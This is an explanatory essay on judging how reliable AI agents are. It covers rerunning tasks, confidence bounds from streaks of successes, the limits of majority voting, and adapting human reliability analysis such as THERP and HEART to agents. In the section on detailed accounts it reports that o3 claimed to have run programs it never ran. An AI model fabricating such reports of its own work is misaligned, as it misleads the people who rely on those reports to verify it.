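A programmer who can rewrite the checkout can almost certainly correct a misspelt product name, because the harder job uses the skills needed for the easier one. Agents don't acquire skills in the same order as people. If two jobs are similar in size, guessing that an agent is more likely to fail the one people find harder may be right only about six times in ten. Success on a hard job is some evidence that an agent can do easier ones, but the developer should still include a few trivial jobs in any trial.

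People also expect someone who has done a job once to be able to do it again. A programmer who has fixed the discount bug remembers how, but a new run of the agent usually starts with no memory of the last one and may take a different approach. In the Princeton tests, two runs of the same task had the same outcome about 72 to 92 per cent of the time, depending on the agent.

One success shows that the agent can do a job, but not that it usually will. If the developer starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, the chance of a second success after the first is 67 per cent. After five successes in five runs, the chance that the next run succeeds is 86 per cent. Agents often solve some tasks nearly every time and fail others nearly every time, so a single success may be stronger evidence of reliability than this calculation implies, but rerunning the task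 a few times is an easy way to check.

The next request may also be worded differently. Rabanser and colleagues had a model write five paraphrases of every instruction and measured how far each agent's accuracy fell. Some models were much more sensitive to rewording than others, although most performed well despite simulated faults in their tools. A developer whose customers will talk to the agent should therefore test it on several phrasings of the same request.

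### Detailed accounts and corrected mistakes

A detailed account from a colleague is good evidence that the work was done, because details take effort to invent and can be checked. A programmer who claims that three tests failed before the fix worked may have to say which three. A language model can produce such details as easily as a short answer. For example, o3 claimed to have run programs on a laptop when it had never run them. Newer models fabricate less often, so their reports are more reliable than those from 2025, but the amount of detail in a report is still only weak evidence that the work was done.

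Schneier and Sanders note that making a model double-check its work helps somewhat, but that models can also give plausible explanations for absurd answers. An agent's description of its own check has the same weakness as its first report. The developer needs to see the test tool's output or, better still, whether the checkout now charges the right amount.

Correcting an agent is also less dependable than correcting a person. People usually remember a serious mistake, but a written lesson helps an agent only if the agent reads and follows it. The developer can test whether it does by starting a new session on a copy of the database and assigning a task where the agent could repeat the mistake.

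If the mistake was random, a few reruns without it are weak evidence that the correction worked. An error that occurred on one run in five would be absent from five reruns about a third of the time even if the correction had no effect. It takes 14 reruns to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Where another outage would be expensive, removing the agent's access is safer than more testing.

### What 60 successes prove

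Now suppose the agent has completed 60 jobs without a failure, and that somebody has checked every result. If f is the agent's true failure rate and the jobs are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − f)^60. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5 per cent:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9 per cent

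If an agent has completed 60 jobs in a row without a failure, we still can't rule out a failure rate of about one in 20, though the true rate may be much lower. The upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of successes in a row, so it takes about 300 to bring the limit down to 1 per cent. A single failure in the 60 jobs would raise the limit to 7.7 per cent.

These limits hold only for the same mix of work. If 50 of the 60 jobs were edits to product descriptions and 10 were changes to code, the limit for code changes alone is 26 per cent. A month with more coding could therefore go much worse than expected from the record. Software engineers use the term "operational profile" for how often each kind of task comes up in use, and Zhao (2026) bases a method for estimating the reliability of language models on this idea.

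Repeating the same jobs doesn't help much either. If the 60 successes were five runs each of 12 different jobs, they show that the agent is dependable on those 12. But it could still always fail on as many as 22 per cent of other jobs, because only 12 jobs were independent samples.

The same arithmetic applies to the junior programmer, but the developer can reasonably expect more of the programmer because people who are careful in one job tend to be careful in others. The developer has less reason to expect this of an agent. According to Princeton University's *Key Findings*, an agent that is reliable at open-ended research may struggle with structured customer service, and vice versa.

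A new model version or a change of scaffold also weakens the record, because the earlier successes came from a system the shop no longer uses. The record still has some value, since successive versions often have a lot in common, but the 4.9 per cent limit no longer follows from it. Even an unchanged agent can get worse when the databases, tools or documents around it change, which is why Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests regularly. The jobs that an old version failed are good first tests for a new one.

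How long a record needs to be depends on how much harm a failure would do. In *New Paper*, a blog post about their study, the Princeton researchers argue that an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks needs 99.9 to 99.999 per cent accuracy before the unpredictability of its failures stops mattering. Demonstrating that accuracy from successes alone would take between 3,000 and 300,000 successes in a row. Bye (2026) writes in *AI and Operational Boundaries* that an AI engineer may be pleased with 94 per cent correct answers, but that controlling a nuclear reactor requires failure rates of around "10E-6". If that means one in a million, demonstrating it would take about three million successes in a row.

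### Does it help to ask five times?

If five programmers estimate how long a job will take, their errors will partly cancel out, because they have worked on different projects and made different mistakes. Five instances of one model have had the same training, so their errors are less likely to cancel out. Schneier and Sanders nevertheless suggest asking a model the same question repeatedly, in slightly different ways, and combining the answers. A person wouldn't put up with being asked so many times.

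In the simplest version, which researchers call self-consistency, the model answers several times and the software takes the most common answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of PaLM-540B, an older Google model, which got 56.5 per cent of a set of school maths problems right with single answers and 74.4 per cent when the software took the most common of 40 answers.

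Whether voting helps on a question depends on how often the model gets that question right and on whether its wrong answers match. The table shows the results for five independent attempts.

| Right on one attempt | Majority of five is right | Most common answer is right, if no two wrong answers match | At least one of five is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 16% | 54% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 84% | 97% |
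| 70% | 84% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The majority column applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a customer is entitled to a refund. Voting turns a 70 per cent success rate into 84 per cent, but it turns 30 per cent into 16, because the vote strengthens whichever answer the model prefers. If wrong answers are all different, as they might be when the model has to calculate a number, the right answer can win even when the model usually gets the question wrong. (The column assumes that the software picks at random if every answer is different.)

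An agent's average success rate isn't enough to predict how voting will affect its accuracy. If an agent averages 70 per cent because it always gets the same seven questions in ten right and the other three wrong, voting changes nothing. More votes can even make accuracy worse. Suppose an agent is right 90 per cent of the time on half of its yes-or-no questions and 45 per cent of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy is 67.5 per cent with one answer and 69.9 per cent with a vote of five, but about 58 per cent with a vote of 101. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting makes small models less accurate on most hard science problems.

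*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes voting as a way to reach industrial standards of reliability, assumes that errors are independent, that the model fails on each small step less than half the time, and that its wrong answers differ. It justifies independence by the use of different random seeds, which is reasonable for repeated attempts at one step. The assumption about the failure rate is the weak point, because it covers only steps "within the model's capability", and the user may not know which those are. For example, the user can't tell the tax rule that every instance learned wrongly from any other rule.

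The assumption that wrong answers differ may also be getting less safe. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared models with reasoning mode on and off, keeping the weights the same, using 74,944 answers to questions from five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to a question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. Agreement between answers is therefore weaker evidence that they are right. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers in which the model seemed more confident. None of 280 combinations of method, benchmark and model did better than a plain majority vote after correction for the number of comparisons.

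Rewording the question, as Schneier and Sanders suggest, may not solve this. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) describes earlier work arguing that there is a limit to how much voting can help, and that more varied perturbations don't raise it because the errors stay just as correlated. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, changing the prompt made much less difference than changing the model. Rewording is still useful, because an answer that changes with the phrasing probably needs a closer look.

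Voting works best on steps so small that the model rarely gets any of them wrong. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that asks a model for each step repeatedly until one answer leads by a set number of votes. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time on every step and the attempts are independent, requiring an eight-vote lead lets a wrong answer win about once in 43 million steps. A million steps would then have a 98 per cent chance of no errors and would take about ten answers per step. But a single step that the model usually gets wrong would ruin the result.

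A reliable check is more useful than a vote, as the last column of the table shows. Five attempts at a job with a 30 per cent success rate produce at least one correct fix 83 per cent of the time, and a developer who can recognise a correct fix can then choose it. For the discount bug, the developer only has to enter the discount code at the checkout and look at the total. Without such a check, a majority vote can miss correct answers. In the legal test by Manrique and colleagues, at least one of the 15 models got the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent.

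### Would more human-like errors be better?

Schneier and Sanders suggest making AI errors more human and finding new ways to catch them, such as repeated questioning. To make the errors more human, they suggest adapting the training method that helped make ChatGPT successful, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated ones more common. The adapted method could penalise a model more for mistakes that people find hard to understand.

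They didn't test this idea, and it might change what the errors look like but not when they occur. A rater who sees a wrong answer can judge whether a person might have given it, but not whether a person would have failed on that question. LeGris and colleagues found that people and models can give similar wrong answers but fail on different puzzles. More training of this kind could produce plausible mistakes in unexpected places, which are the hardest for a supervisor to catch.

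If training could instead move the errors to tasks that people find hard, old habits of supervision would work better, but the agent would not be much use for checking a person's work. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spots 80 per cent of the hazards in a laboratory and an AI assistant that spots 70 per cent. If they miss hazards independently, only 6 per cent will get past both. If the assistant spots only hazards that the researcher would have spotted anyway, 20 per cent will get through, as many as without the assistant.

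Whether an agent's errors are predictable may matter more than whether they resemble human errors. Rabanser and colleagues take from aviation and nuclear engineering the principle that foreseeable failures are better than rarer, unexpected ones. If the agent that can't handle accents gets 50 of 1,000 product names wrong, a developer who knows its weakness can do those 50 by hand and end up with no errors. If a second agent fails on 20 names at random, the developer has to check all 1,000 or accept about 20 mistakes. The first agent's errors are less human but easier to manage. Until somebody notices the pattern, though, the second agent is better because it makes fewer errors.

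### Borrowing from human reliability analysis

Long before AI agents existed, safety engineers used human reliability analysis to estimate the probability of human errors, such as a control-room operator missing an alarm. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out one early method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), in a 1983 handbook for nuclear power plants. THERP breaks a job into steps that a person gets either right or wrong, takes a base error probability for each step from a table, and adjusts it for the circumstances. Analysts still use some of its numbers, according to *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024).

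A later method, HEART (the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique), starts from a general type of task instead of separate steps. Its formula is

P = P₀ × [(F₁ − 1)A₁ + 1] × [(F₂ − 1)A₂ + 1] × …

Here P₀ is the base error probability for that type of task, each F is the most that a factor such as time pressure can multiply it by, and each A is the share of that effect, from 0 to 1, that the analyst thinks applies. Suppose the base probability is 0.3 per cent. Time pressure could multiply it by up to 11, and the analyst thinks 40 per cent of that effect applies, which gives a multiplier of 5. Inexperience could multiply it by up to 3, and the analyst thinks half of that effect applies, which gives a multiplier of 2. The estimate is then 0.3 × 5 × 2, or 3 per cent.

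This arithmetic doesn't depend on the worker being human. Simon French writes in a review of the field that early human reliability analysis treated people like any other component that could fail. The factors are harder to carry over to agents. The left column below follows the standard list in *Performance Shaping Factors*, a set of online notes on nuclear safety.

| Factor for people | Nearest counterpart for agents | How close it is |
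| --- | --- | --- |
| Available time | Limits on text, steps or running time | Partial: an agent can run out of time but doesn't panic |
| Stress | None known that works in the same way | Poor |
| Complexity | Length and difficulty of the task | Good across a wide range of tasks, weak between similar ones |
| Experience and training | Similar tasks in the training data, plus saved notes | Partial: experience doesn't build up by itself |
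| Procedures | Instructions and their wording | Good, though harmless rewording can matter more |
| Design of the equipment | Tools and scaffold | Good: a different harness can change results greatly |
| Fitness for duty | Perhaps an overfull context window | Poor: rest makes no difference |

The list also lacks some things that affect agents, such as a new model version or an answer form with no place to report a broken tool.

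The method should be easier to apply to agents in one respect, because researchers can make an agent repeat a task hundreds of times under different conditions, but can't make a human operator repeat an emergency that often. Rabanser and colleagues already do something close to this when they divide an agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its normal accuracy. If rewording cuts accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, their score is 0.9. But the error rate nearly doubles, from 10 to 19 per cent, so in human reliability analysis rewording would have a multiplier of 1.9.

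THERP also accounts for errors that occur together, which matters for agents that share weights. If p is the usual chance of failure, then after one action fails, the chance that a second also fails is (1 + 19p)/20 under "low" dependence, (1 + 6p)/7 under "moderate" dependence and (1 + p)/2 under "high" dependence. The corresponding correlations between the two failures are 0.05, 0.14 and 0.5. The intraclass correlations that Mustahsan and colleagues measured for repeated attempts by one model were 0.30 or higher, above THERP's moderate level. With a failure rate of 2 per cent and high dependence, a second instance asked to repeat a failed job would fail 51 per cent of the time.

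Attempts to bring AI into human reliability analysis have mostly dealt with people who work with it. Skogstad and colleagues note that existing methods have fixed categories with no place for AI, and that an AI system that keeps changing would soon make any analysis out of date. Analysts could treat AI as part of the operator's equipment, but the published values were not set with AI in mind, so Skogstad and colleagues would prefer new task types and factors. *Human Reliability Analysis*, another page of the nuclear safety notes, likewise concludes that three established methods need to be extended to cover operators with AI advisers. It describes the NRC's IDHEAS-ECA as the most natural starting point because that method already covers coordination between teams. As of April 2026, there were no measurements from nuclear plants on which to base the new values.

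Bye is less concerned about the human side, arguing that modern methods should still work when the technology around a person changes because they start from the person's role. He leaves open whether analysts can treat the AI part separately or must study the person and the AI as one system. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) uses language models to simulate a team of human operators. If models fail at different points from people, such simulations could underestimate some human errors and include others that people wouldn't make.

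Two proposals come closer to analysing the AI's own errors. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) combines human reliability analysis with engineering measures such as the average time between failures. The consultancy Human Reliability wants to extend SHERPA, a related method that lists the ways each step of a task can go wrong, to teams that include AI. Neither appears to provide a table of base error rates and multipliers drawn from measurements, as THERP does for people. The repeated tests needed to produce such a table for agents already exist, but a new model version could make its numbers obsolete within months.

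### Human habits that still work

People who find one mistake in a colleague's work usually look for others, and this suspicion is also sound for agents. Schneier and Sanders argued that AI errors don't cluster, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites results that suggest otherwise for SWE-agent, an early coding agent that ran on GPT-4. Its edits to a file eventually succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time, but only 57.2 per cent after an edit had failed. Some files are harder to edit, which may explain part of the gap, but a reviewer has reason to look more closely after a failure whatever the cause.

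It's also reasonable to worry more about long jobs. If every step has to be right and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, a job of 69 or more steps is more likely to fail than succeed. Agents can notice and repair mistakes, so this is only a rough baseline, but longer tasks do have lower success rates.

Besides individual suspicions, organisations can reuse some of their safeguards against human error. Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, connect weaknesses in agents to familiar human safety errors and argue for making the whole system safe without relying on each agent to behave well. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) discusses giving some agents the job of criticising others, much as a company has compliance officers. It also considers having every agent look out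 for possible failures, as staff do in organisations known for their safety, but this requires more capable agents. If the agents all use the same model, they may overlook the same mistake.

Bye advises nuclear plants to limit what an AI system can do, test it on exactly that work, and keep a backup that doesn't depend on it. Anyone who has supervised a trainee would find this advice familiar. How much supervision an agent needs depends on what happens to its mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite being unreliable because a person usually reviews the code before anyone uses it. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of jobs and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to the shop's developer, but it shouldn't issue refunds overnight with no one checking them.
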